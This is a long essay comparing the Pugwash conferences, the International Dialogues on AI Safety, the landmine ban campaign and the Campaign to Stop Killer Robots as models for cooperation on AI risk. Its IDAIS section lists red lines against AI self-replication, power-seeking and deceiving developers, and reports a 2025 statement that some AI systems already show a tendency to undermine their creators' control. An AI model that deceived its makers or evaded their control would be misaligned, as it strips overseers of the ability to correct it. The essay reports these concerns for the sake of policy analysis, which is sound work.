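Pugwash was an informal forum for its participants, but its organisers ran it more like a formal organisation. It had a secretary general, a committee that met two or three times a year, and national groups, which numbered ten by 1962 and 22 by 1967. Pugwash's statements did not bind participants' employers, so the organisers could build this structure without asking participants to give up any freedom.

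### The test ban and the automatic stations

By 1962 the American, British and Soviet governments had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests for four years. Other countries could detect most tests in the air or under water from a distance. Underground tests were harder to identify, because the tremor from a small explosion can look like an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but Soviet leaders regarded foreign inspectors as spies.

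At the 1962 conferences in England, scientists discussed automatic seismic stations, which would record tremors without staff. If the Soviet Union accepted some on its territory, other countries would get better data and might need fewer inspections.

The idea reached both leaders within weeks. Khrushchev took up the test ban in a private letter of 28 September (*Khrushchev to Kennedy*, 1962). Kennedy agreed with him on 8 October that the Pugwash conference had produced interesting suggestions, particularly those of the British scientists Bullard and Penney (*Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*). Penney was an insider who had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb.

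Khrushchev and Kennedy drew different conclusions from the suggestion. Khrushchev had mentioned two or three stations in earthquake zones. Kennedy replied that his scientists thought it would take many more, and that the machines would still leave some tremors unexplained, so "a modest number of on-site inspections" would also be needed.

The exchange continued after the Cuban missile crisis. The US State Department's *December 1962*, a list of diplomatic documents, records that the Soviet ambassador and an American official discussed Khrushchev's acceptance of inspections in principle on 28 December. In January Khrushchev agreed to move two of the proposed stations to suit Kennedy. American and Soviet negotiators then took up inspections, and the department's *January 1963* lists comments on automatic stations among the attachments to their talk of 16 January. The Soviets offered two or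 three inspections a year, but the Americans would not accept fewer than seven. The treaty the three governments signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

An idea can rarely be traced from a private meeting into the private letters of two heads of government, and this one got there impressively fast. But the 1963 treaty did not need automatic stations, because it did not cover the tests they were meant to detect. Kennedy had already written in October that a treaty of this kind was within reach. The proposal for stations may have helped keep the negotiations going over the winter, though that would be hard to measure.

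### Would governments have acted anyway?

Historians have made a stronger claim for Pugwash on missile defence. If one side builds a system to shoot down incoming missiles, the other can respond by building more missiles, and both will have spent a fortune without becoming safer. In the 1960s American scientists put this argument to Soviet colleagues, many of whom thought it absurd to object to defence. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which tightly restricted such systems. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, the main scholarly work on the Soviet side of Pugwash, highlights the role of the conferences in preparing this treaty and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* also credits contacts between scientists with contributing to the ABM Treaty. Evangelista argues that few people in the Soviet state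 could change policy, so scientists could achieve a lot with access to them and almost nothing without it.

One objection is that the treaty had other causes. Experts in the United States had worked out the case against missile defence, and their government had adopted it as its negotiating position. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study for philanthropists, suggests that if the talks had any effect, it was to make Soviet negotiators willing to propose extensive limits. But it says the treaty probably did not depend on this, because ordinary bargaining might have led to a similar result. Governments also had their own scientific channels. According to the National Security Archive, the American, British and Soviet leaders sponsored a conference of experts in Geneva in 1958 to study how to detect nuclear tests.

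Others have suspected that governments used the meetings for their own ends. Kraft and colleagues cite critics who portrayed Western arms control scientists as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. They also report that Lawrence Scheinmann doubted in 1971 that Pugwash was consistently non-governmental, since communist countries sent official delegations. Western governments may also have used scientific exchanges for their own ends. The historian John Krige has claimed that intelligence gathering played a role in the exchanges around President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme.

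I don't need

 to trust your motives to learn from you, a participant on either side might have answered. A government that sent delegates to spread propaganda or collect information still had to let them hear the other side's arguments, and it might get back a report that it had not expected.

Privacy made the talks possible, but it also makes them hard to judge. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) lists it among the main obstacles to research, and many government records remain secret. Admirers still make generous claims. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits Pugwash with influence on the 1963 test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ABM Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted one of the AI dialogues and so has some interest in the comparison.

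### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four scientists convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before governments held their first AI Safety Summit. They were Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing; Stuart Russell of Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI organised the meeting with Russell's research centre and the Ditchley Foundation. The Safe AI Forum, which began as a FAR.AI project, has since run the series with different partners each time.

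| Meeting | Main subject | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Registration of powerful models, outside audits, shutdown of any system that crosses a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | Five specific prohibitions, with access to markets as the reward for compliance |
| Venice, September 2024 | Enforcement | Emergency plans, proof of safety before release, research on verification |
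| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people | Safety tests, red lines that outsiders can verify, systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Joint prevention, tests before release, controls on access, shared warnings |

The statements became more specific at first. At Ditchley Park, the signatories asked for red lines without naming any (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). Five months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) listed five. Under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself, or mislead its makers about its ability to do any of these things.

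In Venice the scientists turned to how rival states could check each other. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes that developers submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that a system is safe. The signatories also wanted research into methods, including mechanisms on AI chips, that would let one country verify another's claims without seeing its secrets. In 2023 and in Beijing they had asked developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but in Venice they softened this to a request for funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who took part, explained the need for emergency plans by asking "who are you going to call?" if scientists found a model that was starting to improve itself, in a New York Times report carried by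 Portside as *A.I. Pioneers Call for Protections Against 'Catastrophic Risks'*.

The signatories had earlier made predictions about AI, but in Shanghai in 2025 they wrote that some systems already showed the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control.

The London meeting, held at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, changed the emphasis again. The signatories of its declaration warned that within a year people with few resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). The full text, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), calls on governments and developers to set capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delayed release, under a legal compact instead of voluntary promises, and assigns a particular responsibility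 to the United States and China. Loss of human control, the central worry of the earlier statements, appears mainly as a further risk to prepare for.

The subject changed partly because the danger from hackers had become more pressing. The new subject, misuse by outsiders, also suits the audience. It is what Obach calls a bridge issue, because criminals and terrorists threaten both Washington and Beijing, and neither government has to admit that its own companies are the problem before it cooperates.

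### Has any government acted on a statement?

The organisers have had their best access in China. On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this is the organisers' own account, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything. About ten weeks later, a representative of the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI offered the dialogue as an inspiration for international red lines in a speech at the AI summit in Seoul.

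China's leaders have since talked more about AI risk. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of such remarks compiled by the American research institute MIRI, quotes Premier Li Qiang calling in July 2025 for a global framework for governing AI as soon as possible. Li was speaking at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which opened the day after the Shanghai dialogue closed. His speech was probably written before then, so the dialogue's statement is unlikely to have prompted it. A year later, President Xi Jinping made his first known mention of the risk of losing control of AI at the same conference. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* cautions that he may not have meant the same thing by this as AI safety researchers do. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's leading theory journal treated human control more broadly, as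 the preservation of human judgement and power.

The closest match between a statement and official policy came in September 2026. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the American and Chinese governments proposed to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The Venice signatories had asked for incident reporting between countries two years earlier. Nobody has shown that the officials took the idea from Venice, and alert systems were already familiar from the Cold War.

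Other channels could also have carried it. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in a separate unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Governments also have their own reasons to talk. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that official talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Critics attributed the same motive to governments at Pugwash, and these former officials openly cite it as a reason to hold AI talks.

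The lack of proof that IDAIS has influenced policy should not count too heavily against it. The best evidence for Pugwash's influence on the test ban comes from private letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev, and the American government classified Kennedy's as top secret. If a Chinese or American official has cited an IDAIS statement in a memo, the public may not learn of it for decades.

### What the form needs, and what it cannot do

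The dialogues rely on a small group of people who keep taking part. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists between 19 and 32 signatories for each of the first four statements, and only six people signed all four: Bengio, Yao, Russell, Hadfield and the heads of the two organising bodies, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists all four IDAIS founders on the steering committee of a scientific exchange in Singapore in May 2026, again in their individual capacities. These overlapping meetings help participants get to know each other well, but the same few people may come to represent "China" and "the West" everywhere.

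Someone must also do the organising between meetings. Rotblat did it for Pugwash for sixteen years, on what he called a "shoestring" budget. He and his colleagues saved on travel by scheduling conferences next to large scientific congresses that participants would attend anyway. After Dubrovnik they postponed the proceedings until their office could afford secretarial help. The Safe AI Forum does this work for IDAIS. In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, Heide led a delegation to Tsinghua for talks with Yao and others.

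The source of the money can matter more than the amount. The campaigning of Eaton, Pugwash's early funder, came to look pro-Soviet, especially to Americans, and the Continuing Committee broke with him in its third year to protect its reputation for neutrality. In the 1960s the host country's national science academy usually paid instead, which made funding steadier but also gave governments a way to influence Pugwash. An AI dialogue faces a similar choice. If it depends on one wealthy donor, people may suspect it of sharing the donor's politics, and if it depends on state-funded institutes, they may suspect government influence.

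Signatures on the dialogues' statements cannot commit the signatories' organisations. The Beijing signatories included the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic, signed in Venice and Shanghai. If the organisers had asked for company commitments, these people would probably have had to stay away or consult lawyers over every sentence.

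A private meeting of experts also cannot mobilise the public. Educating the public was one of Pugwash's three founding aims, but Krige has questioned whether it was a "movement" at all, given how little it had to do with protest. Public pressure came from elsewhere. When Kennedy argued for banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, he gave fallout as the reason, calling it a cause of "grave concern to all peoples of the world". Scientists had helped to alert people to fallout, but a conference of a hundred or so guests could not have created that concern.

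Pugwash-style meetings may also work less well outside science. Pugwash participants had similar training and could argue over the same seismic data. A union official and an AI safety researcher have less shared knowledge to start from, which makes private meetings across camps harder. Examples of such meetings include the AI conferences of 2015 and 2017 and the closed meeting in New Orleans that preceded the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

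### Trust, information sharing, joint action and durability

Trust at Pugwash survived serious conflict between the participants' governments. Scientists from East and West met in Dubrovnik eleven months after the Cuban missile crisis, and Kubbig (1998) describes the scientists as icebreakers during the Vietnam War too. The core members of IDAIS have returned for five meetings in two and a half years, while the United States and China have competed over AI. No public quarrel has yet tested the ties among IDAIS members.

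Pugwash was good at sharing information. The seismic proposal, for example, quickly made its way into the leaders' letters. Through IDAIS, Chinese officials have heard foreign scientists' concerns directly. It is not known whether IDAIS members privately warn each other about dangerous systems, and they might have to break their employers' rules to do so.

Joint action in both forums has mostly meant agreeing on a text. That is hard for people from rival states, and the London signatories did so on subjects close to national security. But neither forum required its participants to defend the text together once their governments or employers objected.

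Pugwash has outlasted its first donor, Rotblat's term as secretary general and the Cold War, and it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat in 1995. Its committee and national groups probably account for much of its durability, since they could recruit new participants as the founders aged. IDAIS is only three years old and still relies on its four founders and one organising body. It will face a harder test when one of the founders withdraws, or when Beijing or Washington discourages its scientists from attending.

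## The landmine campaign and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

The Pugwash scientists could get an idea to Kennedy, but they had no mass membership to press legislators about it. The campaigners who set out in the early 1990s to ban antipersonnel landmines built a mass membership. Their International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) grew from six organisations to more than a thousand in five years. In December 1997, 121 governments signed a treaty in Ottawa banning the weapon.

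The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which launched publicly in London in April 2013, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. It adopted the landmine campaign's structure and involved several of its organisers. After thirteen years it has not won a treaty, unlike the landmine campaign, so a coalition's structure alone does not determine whether it succeeds.

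### A coalition without an office

In 1991 the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and Medico International, a German health charity, asked Jody Williams to organise a campaign against mines. She had worked for a relief group for El Salvador. Williams told the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL, 2012) that the word "international" sounded grandiose, since the members were one American group and one German one. Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, the Mines Advisory Group and Physicians for Human Rights joined them in October 1992, which is usually given as the founding date.

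*A Campaign to Sweep Away Danger* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 1997) reports that none of the six organisations was especially large, rich or famous, but mines affected the daily work of every one. Handicap International supplied artificial limbs, and its American director, Susan Walker, said its staff "got tired of putting legs on people". In rural Cambodia, health workers would not travel on mined roads, so vaccination stopped and polio came back. A refugee agency, a farming charity or a children's group could each have its own reason to want mines gone, much as the pure food campaigners each had their own complaint about adulterated food.

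In 1993 the six founders set up a steering committee and formally recognised Williams as coordinator, according to *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, a history on the Nobel Prize website. They enlarged the committee in 1996 and 1997. The new members included the national campaigns of Afghanistan, Cambodia, Kenya and South Africa, which gave people from mined countries a say in strategy.

Members of the landmine campaign met regularly to agree on strategy and plan joint action. Otherwise, as Williams (1999) explains in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, each organisation and national campaign did whatever suited its own mandate and political culture. Handicap International collected 320,000 signatures in France, while the American campaign sent a "Ban Bus" from Berkeley to Ottawa. The founders did not open a central office because they wanted members to do the work themselves.

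The landmine coalition's approach resembles the opt-in model, but the coalition had less reason to worry about members skipping difficult campaigns because it ran only one. A church that disliked lobbying could collect signatures instead.

Williams's account of a coalition with no secretariat leaves out how much the coalition relied on one member. The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation sponsored the international campaign and employed Williams, paying her $61,000 a year by 1997. The foundation's president, Bobby Muller, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that its landmine work, including the American national campaign, might cost nearly $3 million that year. In practice, the coalition had a small secretariat that belonged to one member. This was the kind of hidden power that Jo Freeman had warned about. Nobody had to ask who was in charge as long as the foundation and the other members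 wanted the same things.

Observers at the time gave e-mail much of the credit for holding so many groups together. Ken Rutherford, who took part in the movement and later studied it, argues in *The Landmine Ban and NGOs* that new communications technology cut the cost of building and maintaining the coalition. Williams thinks people have exaggerated e-mail's importance. The early members relied on fax and telephone and did not fully switch to e-mail until well into 1996. By then the campaign had already persuaded friendly governments to meet as a bloc, so e-mail cannot explain that success, though it probably made later growth cheaper. Williams gives at least as much weight to travel and personal friendships.

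Reports from members in dozens of countries also made the coalition useful to officials. According to Williams, the campaign often heard of developments before governments did, which helped build confidence between them.

### From a weak treaty to a strong one

When the landmine campaign began, a treaty on landmines already existed. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which governments agreed under the United Nations in 1980, covers particular weapons in separate protocols. Its second protocol restricted the use of mines "where feasible", and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes it as putting the needs of armies before civilian lives. The member states finished reviewing the convention on 3 May 1996 without agreeing to a ban. They decide by consensus, so any government can block a change.

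That spring, the campaign had called on governments that favoured a ban to identify themselves and meet with it in Geneva. The first meetings were tentative, and some campaigners worried that the governments would take over the effort and weaken it. On the day the review conference closed, Canada offered to host a meeting of pro-ban governments in October.

At that meeting the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged the other governments to negotiate a simple ban within a year. Williams writes that even the governments most committed to a ban were horrified. But they had come to Ottawa to plan a ban and had signed a declaration in favour of one, so refusing would have been awkward. Austria, which had already banned landmines at home, wrote a draft. According to Human Rights Watch, 111 delegations came to Vienna in February 1997 to discuss it. Negotiators met again in Brussels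 in June and settled the text in Oslo in September.

The United States came to Oslo demanding exceptions, above all to keep mines in Korea, where it had 37,000 troops. The Acronym Institute reported that Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some American demands, but most delegations, especially those from heavily mined countries, wanted no exceptions. Delegates also reasoned that China and Russia would not sign any clear ban soon, so even a text weak enough for Washington would not bring them in.

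The Oslo talks did not require consensus, so the United States could argue its case but had no veto. The final treaty was stronger than the draft, and Williams thinks this may have been a first for such talks. She is partisan, but the failure of the review conference a year earlier supports her view that consensus would have ruined the treaty.

The campaign won the landmine treaty without the United States, China or Russia, and its founders disagreed about how much this mattered. Williams celebrated smaller states for standing up to a superpower, while Muller said, "Without the U.S., everybody out there doesn't mean a hill of beans." The treaty still became binding international law on 1 March 1999, and 81 states had ratified it by that September.

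### The prize nobody could spend

In October 1997 the Nobel Committee split the Peace Prize, worth about $1 million, equally between the campaign and Williams. Some campaign members wished the committee had honoured more people, or fewer. Kathryn Wolford of Lutheran World Relief said that singling out one person probably made the tensions in the coalition worse.

Some of the tension was about manners. After the award, Williams called President Clinton a "weenie" and a "coward" for refusing to sign. Richard Walden, whose charity promoted mine clearing, pointed out that the campaign had won over mainstream groups that were not used to insulting governments. Muller, whose foundation held contracts with the American government's aid agency, said that Williams did not necessarily speak for the foundation or the campaign. Members had been free to campaign in their own way, but once television coverage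 presented Williams as the voice of a thousand organisations, her style affected all of them.

The foundation then dismissed Williams abruptly, without giving a public reason, as Karacs (1998) reported in *Dispute freezes Nobel landmine cash*. Members met in Frankfurt in February 1998 to discuss the campaign's future. Thomas Gebauer of Medico International denied that they had sacked Williams, but said she would hand the daily running of the campaign to a staff member and perhaps become an "ambassador-at-large". Activists had expected Williams to give up her half of the prize. The campaign could not touch its own half until its members settled who controlled the money.

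The coalition had rules for strategy but hardly any for property. It had not needed them while the foundation held the grants and paid the coordinator. The prize gave the members something valuable that they owned jointly, just as the relationship between the foundation and the coordinator broke down. The coalition was informal and had no central office, which had worked well enough for getting a treaty signed but left it badly equipped for a dispute over money.

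### An organisation built after the victory

The landmine campaign became more formal after it had won. By 2001 it had a 13-member coordination committee, seven staff and a general meeting every two years, according to Landmine Monitor's *International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (2001). About 160 participants from 80 national campaigns came to the meeting in Washington that March and adopted an action plan that members had spent six months drafting. By then Williams had become an ambassador for the campaign, as Gebauer had suggested, and someone else coordinated it.

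The treaty helped by setting deadlines. Governments had to destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined land within ten, and somebody had to check whether they did. At Frankfurt, the members had made developing an annual report a priority (Landmine Monitor, 1999). The report, Landmine Monitor, drew on researchers around the world. In April 2002, more than 90 researchers and campaigners from 75 countries met in Paris to review their drafts.

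The treaty's drafters deliberately gave it no secretariat because they preferred to spend the money on clearing mines, so the campaign filled part of the gap. It kept an officer in Geneva almost constantly, and governments regularly invited it to the committee that coordinated work on the treaty. The ICBL itself now describes its monitor as the treaty's "de facto monitoring regime". A coalition that supplies information governments need has a better reason to exist than one that only issues appeals.

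The campaign also outgrew its first host, the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Landmine Monitor's *International Campaign to Ban Landmines* for 2002 lists 13 organisations on the committee. They included only two of the six founders, Handicap International and Human Rights Watch, and the Foundation was not among them. The landmine campaign had found other donors and leaders in time, whereas the Wisconsin Labor-Environmental Network had collapsed when its unions could no longer support it.

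In 2011 the ICBL merged with the Cluster Munition Coalition, which had formed in 2003 to oppose bombs that scatter many smaller ones, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. That coalition had won its own treaty in 2008, also outside the UN convention. The merged organisation has two campaigns and a shared governance board, whose members include Humanity & Inclusion (formerly Handicap International) and Human Rights Watch.

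The treaty suffered its worst setback in 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would withdraw. All five border Russia and wanted mines to defend against it, and all had left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine, which Russia had invaded, announced that it was suspending its obligations. The campaign had the staff, members and expertise to object, but it could not make those governments feel safe. A better organised coalition might have made leaving more embarrassing, though that probably would not have outweighed their fear of invasion.

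### The same organisers, a different weapon

Human Rights Watch also helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign's first coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, had worked alongside Williams in Oslo in 1997, responding to drafts of the landmine treaty. The steering committee included Mines Action Canada and the Association for Aid and Relief, Japan, which had both served on the landmine campaign's committee. It also included Pugwash, which had finally joined a public campaign, and the Nobel Women's Initiative, which Williams had helped to found.

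The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, has since grown to more than 250 organisations in some 70 countries and has an executive director, Nicole van Rooijen. Like the landmine campaign, it moved from a coordinator at a member organisation towards leadership of its own, but it did so before it had won anything.

Several other organisations press for the same treaty, including the Future of Life Institute, a prominent AI safety organisation with a head of military AI governance. Humanitarian groups care chiefly about civilians and the laws of war, while much of the AI safety community also worries about what happens when people hand lethal decisions to machines. The two groups can ask governments for the same treaty without accepting each other's reasons.

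### Twelve years of talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014, in the same forum that failed to ban landmines in 1996. Its 128 members still decide by consensus. Progress has been slow, and at times the convention has barely functioned. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the states' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, and they skipped the general debate and approved dates for the next year.

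The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so its votes are a better measure of support. In December 2023, 152 states voted for its first resolution on autonomous weapons and four voted against. A year later, the vote was 166 to three. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 states supported another resolution on 29 October 2026. None of these votes obliged anyone to negotiate. A government can vote for further discussion without wanting a ban, and losing a vote doesn't force the states that build the weapons to change their plans.

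In September 2026 an expert group under the convention agreed a report on the subject. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which advocates a treaty, calls the report heavily watered down. Attention then moved to the convention's review conference in November. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and the president of the Red Cross had said the conference "offers the clearest path available" towards binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

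Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed that states negotiate for fifteen days a year for the next two years and finish a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries wanted to finish in 2027. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the conference. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules.

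Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text changed over its last two days. By Thursday evening, objectors had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording in diplomatic texts. On Friday afternoon, the chair's text referred to a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. Over the following hours, the majority gave up the word "protocol" and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text called for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions, and by half past three both had been removed.

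The conference instead decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the talks, called this a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it disappointing (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The campaigners' description is closer to the truth. States now have a mandate to draft something, but they have not settled what the text must contain or whether it will bind anyone, and the United States or Russia can still stop it at any stage.

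The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) quotes the Brazilian ambassador saying that states could not leave the table "with empty hands", which helps explain why the states that wanted a treaty made concessions in Geneva. They needed Russia's agreement to get any result at all. The majority in Oslo had much less reason to make concessions because it could finish the landmine treaty without the United States.

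### How much did form explain?

The two campaigns were far more alike in their organisation than in anything else.

| | Landmines | Killer robots |
|---|---|---|
| Public launch | October 1992 | April 2013 |
| Members | Over 1,000 organisations by 1997 | Over 250 organisations |
| Leadership | Steering committee, with a coordinator at a member organisation until after the treaty | Steering committee, with a coordinator at a member organisation and later an executive director |
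| Demand | Ban every antipersonnel mine | Ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others |
| Main talks | Outside the UN convention, with no national veto | Inside the UN convention, by consensus |
| Result | Treaty signed after five years | Mandate to "elaborate" an instrument after thirteen |

The most obvious cause of the campaigns' different results is the rule for the talks, which required every state to accept a text. If each of the convention's 128 states had independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would have accepted it only about 28% of the time. The real odds were much worse, because a few powerful states had already made their opposition clear. Governments choose the rule for such talks, and a coalition can choose only how its own members vote.

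The same consensus rule had blocked a landmine ban in 1996, so governments that supported the campaign negotiated a treaty outside the convention. Norway and other governments did the same for cluster munitions a decade later. This style of campaigning has therefore produced two treaties outside the convention, but the convention has not produced one on autonomous weapons. Its members have sometimes reached consensus, as in 1995, when they agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. Few governments thought they needed such lasers to win a war, whereas the states blocking a treaty on autonomous weapons are investing heavily in them.

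Killer robots campaigners have called for a process outside the convention, and Løvold argues that states serious about the problem must now pursue it there. But the campaign may not have been able to leave earlier, because a coalition cannot convene a treaty conference by itself. The landmine campaign helped bring sympathetic governments together through years of personal contact. It was also lucky that Axworthy took a risk his allies disliked, which its steering committee could not have ordered him to do.

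Leaving the Geneva talks would not settle how useful a treaty is without the main military powers. In 2017 states used the General Assembly to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The argument that Acronym reported from Oslo still favours leaving, because the majority in Geneva weakened its text all night and won no commitment from Russia or the United States. But dozens of ordinary armies used landmines, so a treaty among willing states could remove many of the mines. Fewer states build advanced autonomous weapons, and the leading ones are the least willing to join a treaty. A treaty without them would set a standard and restrain buyers, but it would not cover much of the technology.

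The two campaigns opposed different kinds of weapons, and no coalition could have changed that. When the landmine campaign grew, mines killed or maimed an estimated 25,000 people a year, nearly nine in ten of them civilians. Survivors travelled to speak about what had happened to them, and campaigners found them the most persuasive advocates. In 2013 the killer robots campaign warned mainly about weapons that armies might use one day. AI-assisted weapons have since appeared in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes autonomous weapons as already a reality. But a survivor still can't easily tell whether a person or a program chose the target, so it remains harder to find the equivalent of a landmine survivor.

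A new weapon might be easier to ban before armies have built their plans around it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had its best opportunity then, but lost it as drones became central to the war in Ukraine. AI safety campaigners face the same problem with frontier AI. Before a danger appears, they have few victims to point to, and once it appears, governments and companies may already depend on the technology.

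The landmine campaign also had a simpler demand. An antipersonnel mine is easy to describe, and a government either has some or has none. Weapons have many degrees of autonomy, so states have discussed banning those that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulating the rest. Negotiators in Geneva have to work out which weapons "stop killer robots" covers, and this has given objectors more wording to dispute.

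The landmine campaign's coalition structure may have helped it. Wolford recalled that people in mined countries pushed American charities to go beyond caring for victims and demand a ban. Including them made the campaign's demand bolder. The killer robots campaign also drew on many countries, but no committee structure would have made autonomy easy to define.

The landmine campaign took place in the calm after the Cold War, when Canada and other middle-sized countries felt free to defy Washington, while the killer robots campaign has continued through Russia's war in Ukraine, which led some European states to withdraw even from the landmine treaty.

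### The four questions for each campaign

Trust within the landmine campaign survived a serious quarrel over money and personalities. Its members met in Frankfurt during the dispute, returned for general meetings in 1999 and 2001, and kept Williams as an ambassador. The campaign's link with its former host foundation proved weaker. The killer robots campaign, which has not had to divide a prize, inherited trust from people who had already won a treaty together, and many of its partners have stayed through years of little progress.

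Both campaigns shared information well. The landmine campaign's members learned of developments before some governments did and held daily briefings at treaty meetings. In 2026, Stop Killer Robots published a count of supportive states midway through the conference, in time for campaigners to press the remaining states. Some of the most detailed information came from an allied organisation's newsletter, in which Løvold described overnight changes to the text within hours.

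The landmine campaign's members disagreed about how to talk to Clinton, but they acted together when it mattered most, holding to a total ban in Oslo while the United States pressed for exceptions. The killer robots campaign has kept a common demand for thirteen years and helped win the support of a large majority of states. The supporting governments' text failed under pressure in Geneva, but the campaigners were still demanding binding rules the next day.

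The landmine campaign has outlasted its founding grants, its first coordinator and its host, and it continued after winning its treaty. The staff and rules it adopted after 1998 helped it last, as did the treaty, which gave members regular work. Stop Killer Robots has already lasted more than twice as long as the landmine campaign took to win its treaty. Its next challenge will be getting its members to agree on when to stop waiting for the convention.

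## AI safety and AI ethics researchers, 2015 to 2026

Since 2015, scientists and scholars who study the dangers of AI have mostly met at private conferences and signed open letters, organised by a few nonprofits. They have never built a coalition like the landmine campaign, with its steering committee and general meetings. The conferences and letters brought the heads of rival AI companies together with people who feared their products, but did far less to connect AI safety researchers with AI ethics researchers, who often took no part and sometimes objected in public.

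### Two private conferences

The Future of Life Institute held its first AI conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It invited people who built AI at universities and companies, along with economists, lawyers and ethicists. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, which is stricter than the Chatham House Rule they said they were following. They announced the conference only after it had ended. Talk of superhuman machines could still embarrass scientists in 2015, so the secrecy probably made it easier for them to attend.

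By 11 January 2015, more than 70 people had signed an open letter calling for research on robust and beneficial AI, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included the founders of CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk; the president of AAAI, the main scientific society for AI; a director of Microsoft Research; and the three founders of Google DeepMind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned about superhuman AI for years, also signed. The letter asked only for more research, which few researchers oppose. Within days, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to fund some of it.

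In January 2017 the institute gathered another group at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, among the guests. The organisers wanted to find out whether the guests agreed on how AI should develop. They collected opinions from existing reports, condensed the overlapping ones into a list of principles, then surveyed the guests and revised the list heavily. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles, added new ones and sometimes wrote several competing versions of the same one. The organisers then polled everybody on each version. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) reports that at least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

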